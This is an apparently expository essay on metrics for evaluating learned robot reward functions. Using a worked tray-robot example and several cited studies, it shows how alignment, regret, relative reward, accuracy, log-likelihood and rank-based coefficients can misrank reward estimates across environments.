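In a single room, none of this changes which estimate comes out ahead, at least while the best reward stays positive or all the rewards stay negative. In an average over several rooms it can. Take room 2 as it is and make room 1 ten times larger, so that its routes cost the user 120 and 168. These are the averages over the two rooms:

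| Average over both rooms | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reward, costs only | **0.86** | 0.79 |
| Relative reward, delivery worth 200 points | 0.70 | **0.97** |
| Absolute regret | 24 | **5** |

The better estimate in each row is in bold. A delivery reward that doesn't affect any of the robot's decisions is enough to reverse the ranking by relative reward.

For one user, absolute regret seems the better measure to average. A loss of 48 points in the large room is worse for this user than a loss of 10 in the small one, because the same weights define both. This argument doesn't apply to an average over many users, because their weights have no common scale. A user whose weight vector is ten times longer would count ten times as much. Researchers can fix the length of the vectors, but that is a convention and doesn't make one person's points comparable with another's. Wilde and Alonso-Mora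 chose relative reward for their simulations because it lies between 0 and 1 and, like alignment, has its optimum at 1.

### From the training room to the test room

A more serious difficulty is that all of these scores depend on the room where the estimates are tested. Suppose a researcher trains two learning algorithms in room 1, gets the estimates A and B, and tests both in the same room. B has a relative reward of 1 and A has 0.71, so the researcher keeps B. The robot then moves to room 2, where B's relative reward is only 0.58 and A's would have been 1, although the user and the estimates haven't changed.

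B gives too much weight to people's comfort. This error does no harm in room 1, where the user wants the detour anyway, but in room 2 it sends the robot on a detour the user doesn't want.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora found the same reversal with an actual motion planner. Their robot drives at constant speed along Dubins paths, which consist of straight lines and circular arcs, and the planner can choose the radius of the arcs within limits. The two features are the path's length and squared jerk, a measure of how abruptly the acceleration changes. The user's weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the two estimates err by the same amount in opposite directions. All the rewards are negative.

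| Estimate | Alignment | Regret, first goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | **0.08** | 0.17 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.52 | **0** |

Moving the goal alone reversed the ranking of the two estimates. Alignment rates them as equally good in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between them. The losses are small, though. The lowest relative reward in the table is 0.92, for the estimate (0.6, 0.4) with the first goal.

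### How far the reward can fall

Losses in a new room can be much larger than that. According to Wilde and Alonso-Mora's Theorem 2, even if the relative reward is at least δ in training, for some δ below 1, there can still be test instances where it has no lower bound above 0. The proof is in their supplementary material, but estimate C shows how such a drop can happen.

C = (1, 0) ignores people's comfort, but if the robot trains in the evening, when the building is empty, C has a relative reward of 1. Next morning the robot has a choice between a 20-metre route with nobody near it and a 19-metre route with n seconds close to people. It takes the 19-metre route, whatever n is. The user's cost is 0.6 × 19 + 0.8n = 11.4 + 0.8n, and the other route would have cost 12, so once n is above 0.75,

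relative reward = 12 / (11.4 + 0.8n)

The relative reward is 0.13 at n = 100 and 0.015 at n = 1,000, when the robot spends nearly 17 minutes beside somebody to save one metre. It approaches 0 as n grows.

C is an extreme estimate, and it matters here that its second weight is exactly zero. With the weights (1, 0.001), the robot would also take the 19-metre route at n = 999, with a relative reward of about 0.015. But above n = 1,000 it would take the longer route, and the relative reward would return to 1. Any positive weight on comfort stops the robot from ignoring people once n is large enough, so the theorem can't apply to every estimate in every kind of problem.

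### A lower limit when every feature is a cost

In fact, relative reward has a floor above zero whenever all features are costs and all weights are positive. Let c(T) be the list of a trajectory's costs, such as metres and seconds, none of them negative. Define two numbers:

M = max(w*ᵢ / w′ᵢ) and m = max(w′ᵢ / w*ᵢ)

M is the largest factor by which the estimate undervalues any feature, and m is the largest factor by which it overvalues one. Then

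w* · c(T′) ≤ M × w′ · c(T′) ≤ M × w′ · c(T*) ≤ M × m × w* · c(T*)

The first and last steps follow from the definitions of M and m. The middle step holds because the planner chose T′, so T′ can't cost more than T* under the estimated weights. The user's cost is therefore at most M × m times what it could have been, which means that

relative reward ≥ 1 / (M × m)

For A, both factors are 4/3, so the relative reward can't fall below 0.56 in any room. For B, the factors are 2.14 and 1.2, and the lower limit is 0.39. For C, M is infinite and the limit is 0, which agrees with the collapse in the morning. With two features, the limit is the ratio of two exchange rates. The user accepts 1.33 metres for each second saved and A implies 0.75, so the limit for A is 0.75/1.33 = 0.56.

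The relative reward can come close to this limit in some rooms. Suppose one route is 300 metres long with nobody nearby, and another is 3 metres long with 395 seconds spent close to people. The planner with A chooses the second by a narrow margin. The user's costs are 180 for the first route and 317.8 for the second, so the relative reward is 180/317.8, or about 0.57.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora assume positive weights and say that this involves no loss of generality. That is true as long as features may have either sign, because reversing a feature's sign turns a negative weight into a positive one. But some features may then be benefits while others are costs, and the derivation above no longer holds.

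Relative reward can fall to zero or below if the reward counts empty glasses collected, which the user likes, instead of metres. Each glass adds 0.6 to the user's reward and each second close to someone subtracts 0.8. With A, the robot acts as if a glass added 0.8 and a second subtracted 0.6. It can collect 10 glasses without disturbing anybody, which is worth 6 to the user, or 100 glasses with 75 seconds close to people, which is worth 60 − 60 = 0. Under A's weights the two plans are worth 8 and 35, so the robot collects the 100 glasses and its relative reward is 0. If the second plan took 80 seconds, the relative reward would be negative. A similar example exists for any estimate w′ that doesn't point in exactly the same direction as the user's weights w*, because benefits and costs that cancel under w* don't quite cancel under w′, and with enough glasses the difference determines which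 plan the robot chooses.

So Theorem 2 requires either features of mixed sign or an estimate in which some weight is zero. The lower limit is the same whether the features are all costs or all benefits. The paper's Dubins example meets neither condition, because both of its features are costs and all its weights are positive. M × m is 1.5 for each of the two estimates, so their relative reward cannot fall below 0.67 for any goal.

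This doesn't help a researcher who reports only the training score. In the empty building, a relative reward of 1 is possible with any weight on people's comfort, including 0.001 or one in a billion. We can bound the loss for A because we know its weights and the user's, but we can't infer either from the training score. The theorem therefore applies for someone who has only the score, even when all features are costs.

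A researcher who runs simulations knows both vectors and could report 1/(M × m) next to the relative reward. Unlike alignment, this limit doesn't change when someone measures time in minutes, because the factor of sixty cancels in every ratio. (Mathematicians call the logarithm of M × m Hilbert's projective metric.) But the limit is pessimistic, because it describes the worst room that could exist, and most robots will never work there. If eight weights are random numbers between 0 and 1, as in Wilde and Alonso-Mora's simulation of a drink-serving arm, the smallest is about 0.11 on average, and an estimate that gets such a weight wrong by a factor of ten has a limit of 0.1 or lower. The limit also ranks A above B, which is wrong in room 1. Wilde and Alonso-Mora measured in simulation how much reward robots lose in more ordinary test instances.

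### When a policy has to be trained

So far the planner has always found the best route for its weights. Many robots instead learn a policy by reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through trial and error without guaranteeing that the result is the best policy for the learned reward. To evaluate the reward, researchers train a policy on it and examine the policy's trajectories, or rollouts. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and trace it back to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. They argue that it produces both false negatives and false positives.

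A false negative occurs when the learned reward matches the user's preferences but training fails to optimise it. Suppose the tray robot has learned exactly (0.6, 0.8), but its training algorithm gets stuck on the short route in room 1. The relative reward is 0.71, the same as for A with a perfect planner. In simulation, the researcher can tell the two cases apart by training another policy on the true reward with the same algorithm. If that policy also gets stuck, the learned reward is probably not at fault. This test isn't possible with a real user, because there is no true reward to train on.

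Errors in training can also hide errors in the reward. For example, A would get a perfect score if the algorithm got stuck on the long route in room 1.

Gleave and colleagues' false positives occur when a learned reward is wrong in ways the evaluation doesn't reveal. In their example, an agent can reach three states, X, Y and Z. The user likes X best and Z least, but the agent has learned that X is best and Y is worst. It goes to X, as the user wants, so its regret is zero. If X becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to Z, the state the user likes least. Two of the six possible rankings of the states put X first. A rollout in the original environment can rule out the other four but can't distinguish these two. The number of wrong rankings that pass the test grows quickly with the number of states. With ten states, 362,880 rankings put the user's favourite first.

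This is another form of the tray robot's transfer problem, and testing in several environments reduces it. Gleave and colleagues propose avoiding rollouts altogether by measuring a distance between the two reward functions. Their case against rollouts is strongest when the learned reward has to work in untested environments. If the robot will always stay in one room, a wrong ranking of states it never has to choose between doesn't harm the user.

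### Rewards that fail to train a second robot

Even in an unchanged environment, a robot may behave well without having learned a good reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied methods that learn the reward and the policy at the same time. The agent tries things out, a labeller compares pairs of short clips of its behaviour, a neural network learns a reward from the comparisons, and the agent trains on that reward before producing new clips. Most earlier papers evaluated only this agent, which McKinney and colleagues call the sampler.

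McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward network and used it to train a new agent, the relearner, from scratch. They then scored the relearner and the sampler by the true reward. If the learned reward captures the task, the relearner should do about as well as the sampler.

Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends on its forward speed and effort. A program compared 2,000 pairs of clips, each clip 50 time steps long, and chose between them according to the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained during reward learning, up to 8 million time steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each, 50 in all, using the sampler's algorithm and settings.

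With more training, the samplers performed better but the relearners performed worse. Scoring these rewards by the sampler's behaviour would therefore misrank them for training new agents.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips are responsible. A sampler trained for 8 million steps soon runs well, so nearly all its clips show good running, while the clips from a sampler trained for 1 million steps range from bad to good. A reward network trained mostly on good running may learn to distinguish fine grades of it but give poor guidance to a new agent that can't run yet. This hypothesis leaves open whether the HalfCheetah rewards rank the wrong behaviour highest, or rank the right behaviour highest but are too hard to learn from. In the second case, the failure would resemble one of Gleave and colleagues' false negatives.

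A smaller experiment rules out failed policy search as an explanation for bad behaviour in one environment. The environment is a 20-by-20 grid with a wall across the middle and a gap two cells wide, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. The grid is small enough that the researchers could compute a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly instead of training one. Across 20 random seeds with a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward close to zero.

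The cause was visible in the learned rewards. The samplers spent most of their time inside, so the comparisons included little information about the outer half, where the network's output was close to arbitrary. In some runs, it assigned a high reward to a few outer cells that the user didn't care for. The sampler had settled inside and never found these cells, but the relearner's policy was optimal for the whole grid and went straight to them. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, the accidental peaks mostly disappeared, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' scores hardly changed, so evaluating only the samplers would have shown almost no benefit from averaging.

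On a simpler 10 by 10 grid, where the agent only has to reach a corner, longer training didn't noticeably hurt the relearners, and they did slightly better than the samplers. McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments and true rewards are simple. They say it is unclear whether the relearning failures that earlier work found in Atari games have the same cause, or whether averaging networks would help with larger problems.

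The tray robot cannot fail in this way. Its planner starts afresh for every delivery and compares all the routes, so no earlier training can hide a bad reward. If the weights produce good behaviour in a room once, they will do so in that room again. The failure can occur when a robot's policy and reward are learned together, and it matters if someone wants to reuse the reward, for example with a new robot arm or a better learning algorithm. McKinney and colleagues concede that anyone who needs only a passable policy for the original environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward. But they think a method that yields only a usable sampler hasn't really learned a reward function.

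Later theoretical work explains why a reward that is accurate on average can still lead to bad behaviour. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected error on test data guarantees a low worst-case regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow a large regret. This happens mainly because a policy that optimises the learned reward moves into situations that were rare in the data.

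A building with 1,000 routes that appear equally often in the data illustrates both results. Suppose the learned reward is exactly right for 999 of them, the best of which has a reward of −12. The last route has a true reward of −100, but its learned reward is −5. The average error is only 0.095, yet the planner picks this last route, and the regret is 88. If the average error were below 0.001, the errors would add up to less than 1, so the regret would also be below 1. But this guarantee depends on how often each route appears. If the bad route made up one in a million of the data, the average error would be below 0.0001, and the regret would still be 88.

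A common precaution is to penalise a policy for differing too much from a reference policy, as many methods for training language models on human feedback do. Fluri and colleagues show that similar mismatches between error and regret can occur even with this penalty.

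## How often the two kinds of measure fail in simulated robots

Most examples of an estimate that scores well but behaves badly were constructed to show that this can happen. One is Wilde and Alonso-Mora's Dubins-path example, in which two estimates are equally aligned but moving the goal reverses their ranking by relative reward. With the first goal, the estimate (0.4, 0.6) has a relative reward of 0.98 and (0.6, 0.4) has 0.92. With the second, they have 0.95 and 1.

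The paper's table of these results contains two apparent misprints, neither of which affects the argument. It lists a relative reward of .1 for (0.6, 0.4) with the second goal, but the value must be 1, because the same row shows zero regret and the same reward as the user's best path. It also lists a mean squared error of .01 for the true weights, although the error of a vector compared with itself is 0.

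Wilde and Alonso-Mora also plotted the reward for five different users while varying the estimate. The curves for one goal looked very little like those for the other. But this example has only one vehicle and two goals. To find out whether such failures also occur without hand-picked weights and goals, they ran a larger experiment with random ones.

### Three tasks and a hundred random estimates

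The experiment used three planning problems:

| Task | Number of features | What the features describe |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation along Dubins paths | 3 | path length, jerk, closeness to people |
| Driving simulator | 4 | speed, closeness to another car, staying in lane, orientation on the road |
| Serving drinks with a robot arm | 8 | which drink, and how the arm moves over a plate and a stove |

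The drink-serving trajectories came from a real robot, in Wilde and colleagues' study of slider feedback.

For each task, Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew 100 weight vectors, with each weight a random number between 0 and 1. They picked some of these vectors as users and treated all 100 as possible estimates of each user's weights, so no robot asked questions or learned anything. They planned with each estimate and computed its alignment and relative reward, which gave 100 points for each combination of a user and a task instance. They repeated this with 40 random seeds and report 1,000 such combinations, or 25 per seed.

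They summarised each set of points with two correlation coefficients. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points are to a straight line, and Spearman's does the same after replacing every value with its rank. Both are 1 for a perfect positive relationship and −1 for a perfect negative one. Spearman's is more relevant to misranking because it depends only on the order of the estimates.

The tray robot's three estimates show how much the coefficients can depend on the room. A, B and C have alignments of 0.96, 0.936 and 0.6, and their relative rewards in room 1 are 0.71, 1 and 0.71. Pearson's coefficient is 0.45 in room 1 and −0.45 in room 2, where B has the lowest relative reward of the three instead of the highest. Spearman's is 0 in both rooms. Three points are far too few to draw conclusions from, so the experiment used 100.

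### Alignment and relative reward

The table shows the mean correlation between alignment and relative reward for each task, with the standard deviation in brackets, followed by the lowest and highest values.

| Task | Pearson | Range | Spearman | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.41 (0.28) | −0.30 to 0.96 | 0.50 (0.29) | −0.36 to 0.97 |
| Driving | 0.45 (0.32) | −0.39 to 0.96 | 0.56 (0.23) | −0.17 to 0.97 |
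| Drink serving | 0.45 (0.18) | −0.06 to 0.87 | 0.42 (0.18) | −0.06 to 0.85 |

Better-aligned estimates earn more reward on average, but the relationship is loose and varies widely. For some users and instances, ranking the estimates by alignment gives almost the same order as ranking them by reward. For others the correlation is negative, so choosing the better-aligned estimate would be worse than choosing at random.

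The scatter plots help to explain the spread. Wilde and Alonso-Mora say there are five patterns but list four. In some plots, relative reward rises roughly in a straight line with alignment. In others, most estimates with an alignment above 0.5 already produce nearly optimal behaviour, so alignment greatly understates their quality. In a third group, alignment overstates quality, because relative reward stays low until alignment is very high. For one user of the navigation robot, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 had a relative reward below 0.25. In the remaining plots, alignment is almost no use for predicting relative reward.

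The figure of 0.25 may not mean a quarter of the best possible reward, because Wilde and Alonso-Mora normalised the relative rewards in these plots. If they set the worst estimate in each plot to 0 and the best to 1, 0.25 means a quarter of the way from the worst estimate to the best. This rescaling wouldn't change either correlation coefficient, so it doesn't affect the table.

The same user can also show different patterns in different instances. For two of the five plotted users of the driving simulator, nearly any reasonable estimate was good enough in four of the five instances but not in the other. The weights and their alignments were the same in all five, so the difference must come from what the car could do on the road in each instance.

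### Reward in training and in testing

In the second half of the experiment, Wilde and Alonso-Mora chose one training instance and correlated the estimates' relative rewards there with their relative rewards in other instances. With the tray robot, this correlation is −1 because B is the best of the three estimates in room 1 and the worst in room 2, while A and C tie in both.

| Task | Pearson | Range | Spearman | Range |
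|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.44 (0.23) | −0.50 to 0.97 | 0.45 (0.26) | −0.55 to 0.97 |
| Driving | 0.48 (0.25) | −0.57 to 0.90 | 0.76 (0.19) | −0.07 to 0.95 |
| Drink serving | 0.80 (0.26) | −0.21 to 1.00 | 0.80 (0.28) | −0.17 to 1.00 |

Wilde and Alonso-Mora write that navigation and driving show "only weak correlations". That fits navigation, but driving has a mean Spearman coefficient of 0.76 and a median of 0.83, which seem too high to call weak. The Pearson coefficient of 0.48 shows that the amount of reward in training is a poor guide to the amount in testing. However, the order of the estimates carries over fairly well, which is what matters when choosing between two of them.

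Drink serving is an exception. Its median Spearman coefficient is 0.93, well above the mean of 0.80, so reward carries over almost perfectly in most cases and fails badly in a few. One possible reason is that the choice of drink matters in every instance. An estimate that leads the arm to serve milk to someone who wants juice will probably do so wherever the stove is.

A correlation doesn't directly tell us how often a measure misranks two estimates, but a rough conversion is possible. If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, a Spearman coefficient of 0.5 means that they disagree about the order of 33% of pairs. Guessing would get 50% wrong. Applying the same formula to the mean coefficients gives these approximate shares of misranked pairs:

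| Task | Ranked by alignment | Ranked by reward in one training instance |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 33% | 35% |
| Driving | 30% | 22% |
| Drink serving | 36% | 20% |

These percentages are not results from the paper. Relative rewards don't follow a normal distribution, and many estimates tie because they lead to the same trajectory. Still, the comparison suggests that in two of the three tasks, the reward in a single training instance predicted behaviour elsewhere clearly better than alignment did, even though alignment is not supposed to depend on the instance. The paper's even-handed conclusion obscures this. In navigation, the two measures were about equally poor.

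### What random estimates leave out

The design's biggest weakness is that the estimates weren't learned. When there are three features, two random vectors of positive weights have an average alignment of about 0.80, and when there are eight, the average is 0.76. After many questions, a robot's estimates should be closer to the user's weights than that, and it isn't obvious how the correlations would change.

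The correlations could easily fall in practice, because a random set includes some very bad estimates, which almost any measure can distinguish from good ones, whereas researchers usually compare algorithms that all work reasonably well. But a lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean more harm. In the tray robot's first room, every estimate with an alignment above about 0.97 leads to the right route. If learning brought all the estimates into that range, alignment would have no relationship with reward, but the robot would always take the right route.

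The errors in learned estimates also aren't random. A robot stays unsure about the weights that its questions didn't help to distinguish, and these may hardly affect its behaviour in the training instance. It can then do very well in training with a poor estimate. In Wilde and colleagues' driving task, where the robot did learn, every method ended with a relative reward of at least 0.94. Training scores this close together can't predict much, so the correlation of 0.76 from random estimates may be too high for learned ones.

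The coefficients also don't show how much reward a user loses. If every estimate in an instance earned between 99% and 100% of the best reward, alignment could rank them randomly and the user would lose at most 1% of the best reward. Many of the driving instances were easy in roughly this way, and they count as much towards the mean as instances in which a wrong choice loses a lot of reward. Reporting the average regret for the misranked pairs would have been useful.

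Because alignment depends on the features' units, its correlation with reward also depends partly on how the researchers scaled the features. Wilde and Alonso-Mora say they didn't work out which kinds of features make the problem worse. They also describe their planning problems as relatively simple and leave open how severe the failures are in more complex settings. They didn't study how common the problem is in published work, so we can't infer from their experiment how many published comparisons between learning algorithms would have different results with another measure.

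### Experiments in which the robot learned

A later simulation is closer to how researchers use these scores. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of choosing which trajectories a user ranks. The first uses information gain. The second, CMA-ES, is an evolutionary search method that samples new trajectories near those the user ranked highly. The third, CMA-ES-IG, combines the two. For each method, 100 simulated users completed 30 rounds of ranking four trajectories. The scores summarise the whole course of learning, not only the final estimate.

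| Method | Alignment / regret, 8 features | Alignment / regret, 16 features | Alignment / regret, 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | **0.848** / **0.331** | 0.606 / 1.243 | 0.374 / 2.115 |
| CMA-ES | 0.834 / 0.479 | 0.691 / 0.995 | 0.488 / 1.876 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.828 / 0.393 | **0.717** / **0.759** | **0.517** / **1.453** |

The best values are in bold. The same method has the highest alignment and the lowest regret every time. The two measures give different orders for only one of the nine pairs of methods. With eight features, CMA-ES has slightly higher alignment than CMA-ES-IG, but also higher regret. The difference in alignment is only 0.006, so it may be noise.

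This agreement is much better than the correlations of about 0.5 would suggest, probably because Dennler and colleagues averaged over 100 users, while Wilde and Alonso-Mora looked at single estimates for one user in one instance. Averaging smooths out the jumps that make individual cases unpredictable. If so, alignment could be a fair way to compare algorithms over many simulated users but a bad way to decide whether a particular robot is ready for a particular home. However, the simulation probably favoured alignment, because it was an abstract estimation problem in which no robot had to get around obstacles.

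*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) tested how well learned preferences transfer to new environments. A robot crossed a 15-by-15 grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass. It learned the preferences of ten simulated users on one map, and the researchers tested it on three others. Four of the five learning methods lost between 4.4% and 6.3% of the best achievable reward on average. The fifth, which also asked users about imagined maps, lost 0.7%.

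The average losses were small, but for the four weaker methods the standard deviations were between 13 and 17 percentage points. Losses can't be negative, because no policy can beat the best one, so such a large spread around a small average means that most losses were close to zero and a few were severe. A researcher who tested on a single new map could easily have seen only harmless cases.

Tung and colleagues also counted how often the learned policy chose the same action as the user's ideal policy. Among the four weaker methods, the one that agreed most often, in 93% of grid cells, also lost the most reward. The others agreed in 92%, a tiny difference, but a robot can make fewer mistakes and still lose more reward if its mistakes are more serious. The paper doesn't report how well reward on the training map predicted reward on the test maps, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the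 correlations for driving and drink serving.

Ellis and colleagues tested transfer more directly, by giving 10 of 15 features a different distribution in deployment than in training. Questions chosen to estimate the weights precisely led to worse results in the new domain than questions chosen for the comparisons the robot would face there. The same happened when they used one model of robot arm to learn where a feeding robot should place a spoon, then switched to another model. However, they scored the learned rewards by how well these predicted choices and ranked trajectories, not by the regret of the planned behaviour.

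Some recent studies relate other pairs of measures. In *LEMUR* (2026), which concerns learning from several teachers with different preferences, one method ranked a simulated hopping robot's whole trajectories better than the other methods did, even though it correlated much less with the true reward in individual states. *RoboReward* (2026), which concerns models that assign rewards to robot behaviour, is more encouraging. It reports a strong correlation between the accuracy of a model's rewards and the performance of robots trained on them. This result doesn't show that comparing weights is reliable, because it concerns the accuracy of the rewards themselves.

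Researchers also still use measures that leave out the planner. The 2026 paper on *CRED*, the method that uses questions about imagined maps, replaces the reward lost on test maps with the correlation between true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. For a linear reward and an evenly spaced grid with the same number of values for each feature, this correlation equals alignment computed after multiplying each weight by its feature's range. Unlike plain alignment, it does not depend on the features' units. On a grid covering both of the tray robot's rooms, from 8 to 40 metres and 0 to 15 seconds, A scores 0.98, B 0.90 and C 0.85. A still ranks above B, although in room 1 only B sends the robot along the route the user wants.

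## Predicting which behaviour people prefer

Alignment, regret and relative reward all require the user's true weights, which researchers rarely know when the user is a real person. They can instead ask the person a few more questions, keep the answers out of training, and check how well the learned reward predicts them.

### Accuracy and log-likelihood

Accuracy is the share of the held-out comparisons in which the learned reward is higher for the trajectory that the person chose. Log-likelihood also takes into account how confident each prediction was. The choice model turns the difference in learned reward into a probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the person's N actual answers:

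log-likelihood = (1/N) × Σ ln P(user picks the chosen trajectory over the other | w′)

The best possible value is 0, and a model that gives each option a probability of 0.5 scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. Many papers drop the minus sign and call the result cross-entropy loss, for which lower is better.

When the tray robot's user picks the long route in room 1, estimate A gives that route a cost of 16 and the short one 15.4. With β = 1, A therefore gives the user's choice a probability of 35%. The choice counts as an error in A's accuracy and adds ln 0.35 = −1.04 to its log-likelihood. Estimate B gives the long route a cost of 5.6 and the short one 16.6, so the user's choice has a probability of almost 1 and adds nearly 0 to B's log-likelihood.

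Neither score needs a planner, and the learned reward can have any form. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, relied on this when they taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Ten people each gave eight targets a private score, and the robot learned a reward for the speed and angle of its shots. One method assumed the reward was a weighted sum of speed and angle, which is always highest at the edge of the possible shots and so can't be highest for a target in the middle. The other methods used a Gaussian process, a flexible model that can peak anywhere and has no weight vector to compare with anyone's w*.

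Each method learned from 15 answers and was tested on five random questions per person. The Gaussian process correctly predicted 74% of the test answers when the robot chose its questions actively, and the weighted sum predicted 62%. There were only 50 test answers, so this is a difference of six answers (37 and 31). A Gaussian process trained on random questions also scored 62%, but participants rated its final shot 5.1 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.4 for the weighted sum. The paper reports no significance test comparing these two ratings, so the gap may be partly luck.

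An accuracy of 62% can also be a good result, depending on the person. If the tray robot's user had a rationality coefficient of 0.1, even their true weights would predict only 62% of their choices in room 1.

### One hundred comparisons

Suppose the tray robot's user compares 100 pairs of routes and never makes a mistake. In 94 pairs, one route is much shorter and much less disturbing to people, so all three estimates predict the user's choice with near certainty. Of the other six pairs, five resemble room 2 and one resembles room 1.

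| Estimate | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Regret in room 1 | Regret in room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.8, 0.6) | 99% | −0.010 | 4.8 | 0 |
| B = (0.28, 0.96) | 95% | −0.073 | 0 | 10 |
| C = (1, 0) | 99% | −0.120 | 4.8 | 0 |

Accuracy and log-likelihood both rank A above B, yet in room 1 the robot behaves perfectly with B and badly with A. The 94 easy pairs don't distinguish A from B, so the ranking depends on the other six. If five of those six had resembled room 1 and one had resembled room 2, B would have scored 99% and A 95%.

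A is the better choice if the robot will encounter each room as often as it appears in the test, because A's total regret over the 100 choices is 4.8 and B's is 50. But test questions are rarely sampled from the situations the robot will face, and a robot that will work only in room 1 should use B.

C has the same accuracy as A, although it does not take people into account at all. C has a lower log-likelihood because its one wrong prediction was extremely confident, while A favoured the wrong behaviour only slightly in its one error.

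A short test would probably miss this, because five questions drawn at random from such a mixture have a 73% chance of including only easy pairs, on which A, B and C all score 100%.

Bıyık and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in their simulations, where they generated test trajectories from random actions. Most of these were dull. The simulated car, for example, moved slightly forwards and backwards. They therefore discarded trajectories whose features were too similar to those of others in the test set. They warn that keeping too many of these would have made random questions appear to work as well as carefully chosen ones, or better, because dull trajectories were also common in the training data. Which method scores better can therefore depend on how the researcher filters the test set.

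### Multiplying the weights by ten

Another weakness of log-likelihood is that, unlike accuracy, it depends on the reward function's scale. Multiplying A by ten gives (8, 6). The robot takes the same routes and the accuracy is still 99%, but the cost difference in room 1 grows from 0.6 to 6. The predicted probability of the user's choice there falls from 35% to 0.2%, which lowers the average log-likelihood from −0.010 to −0.060.

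When A is multiplied by 13, its log-likelihood is −0.078, worse than B's −0.073. Scaling can therefore reverse the ranking of two estimates even though it changes no route. The score penalises the longer vector for making wrong predictions with more confidence, which is reasonable only if the aim is to forecast answers.

The remedy is to find the best scale for each candidate before comparing them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) did this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* by fitting a scaling factor on one part of their data and computing the loss on another.

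Careless answers can also distort log-likelihood, because the penalty for a confident error has no limit. If the user clicks the wrong route in one easy pair where the costs differ by 30, the average log-likelihood over 100 pairs drops by 0.3, far more than the difference between A and B. Accuracy drops by only one percentage point.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Instead of choosing between two trajectories at a time, a person can rank a whole set. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how well a reward function reproduces such a ranking. It applies Kendall's tau-b, a standard rank correlation, to the person's ordering and the reward's:

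coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both orderings rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite order. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones.

Their example is a car with four possible outcomes. Driving safely has a reward of 10, staying parked 0, and crashing −50. The fourth is a gamble with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing, so its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

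The one reversed pair matters if its two options are the only ones available, because the car would accept a 10% risk of crashing. If the reward function had instead reversed the order of the gamble and the certain crash, the coefficient would also be 0.67, but the car would still drive safely or stay parked whenever it could.

When there are no ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1. On the tray robot's 100 pairs it is 0.98 for A and 0.90 for B, so it misranks them in room 1 just as accuracy does. Its advantage over log-likelihood is that multiplying the reward by ten doesn't change it. Under certain conditions it is also unaffected by potential shaping, a way of adding rewards without changing the best policy.

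The coefficient also works with a simulated user. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used it to compare the rewards learned by five methods with the true rewards of three simulated tasks. The paper's own method came first in two tasks, with scores of 0.72 and 0.63. In the third, it scored 0.60 and the best competitor scored 0.88. The comparison used trajectories from training, so it gives little information about how the learned rewards would rank unfamiliar behaviour.

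### Does the coefficient help people choose a reward?

Muslimani and colleagues tested their score with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The task was set in a small grid world, where an agent must find food and water and avoid hunger for as much of the time as possible. In each round, participants saw two reward functions and picked the one that seemed to match a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories.

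| Help available | Share of choices that led to the better policy |
|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 0.65 |
| Coefficient added | 0.93 |
| Coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 0.95 |

Participants also reported a lower workload with the coefficient. However, the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the task's own performance measure, the number of time steps without hunger, instead of asking an expert. They then used the same measure to decide which policy was better. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking perfectly reflects the goal, which a real person's ranking may not do.

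The choices were also easy in that, for 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, agents trained on the better one averaged between 30 and 52 steps without hunger, while those trained on the worse one averaged fewer than two. A score that can distinguish success from near-total failure might not distinguish between two reasonably good reward functions.

Twelve trajectories seem to be a workable number in this small world. Muslimani and colleagues computed the coefficient for 54 reward functions, once from 12 trajectories and once from 1,200. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.83. If we ignore ties, about 9% of pairs of reward functions switched order. With 25 trajectories instead of 12, the correlation was 0.93.

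Harder tasks may need far more data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the coefficient to discard unpromising reward functions before training agents for a realistic racing game. The paper tested how well scores based on subsets of 400 preferences predicted which trained agents would be preferred. The scores were reliable only above a certain number of preferences. The main experiments had collected at most 40, so the filter was unlikely to have helped much.

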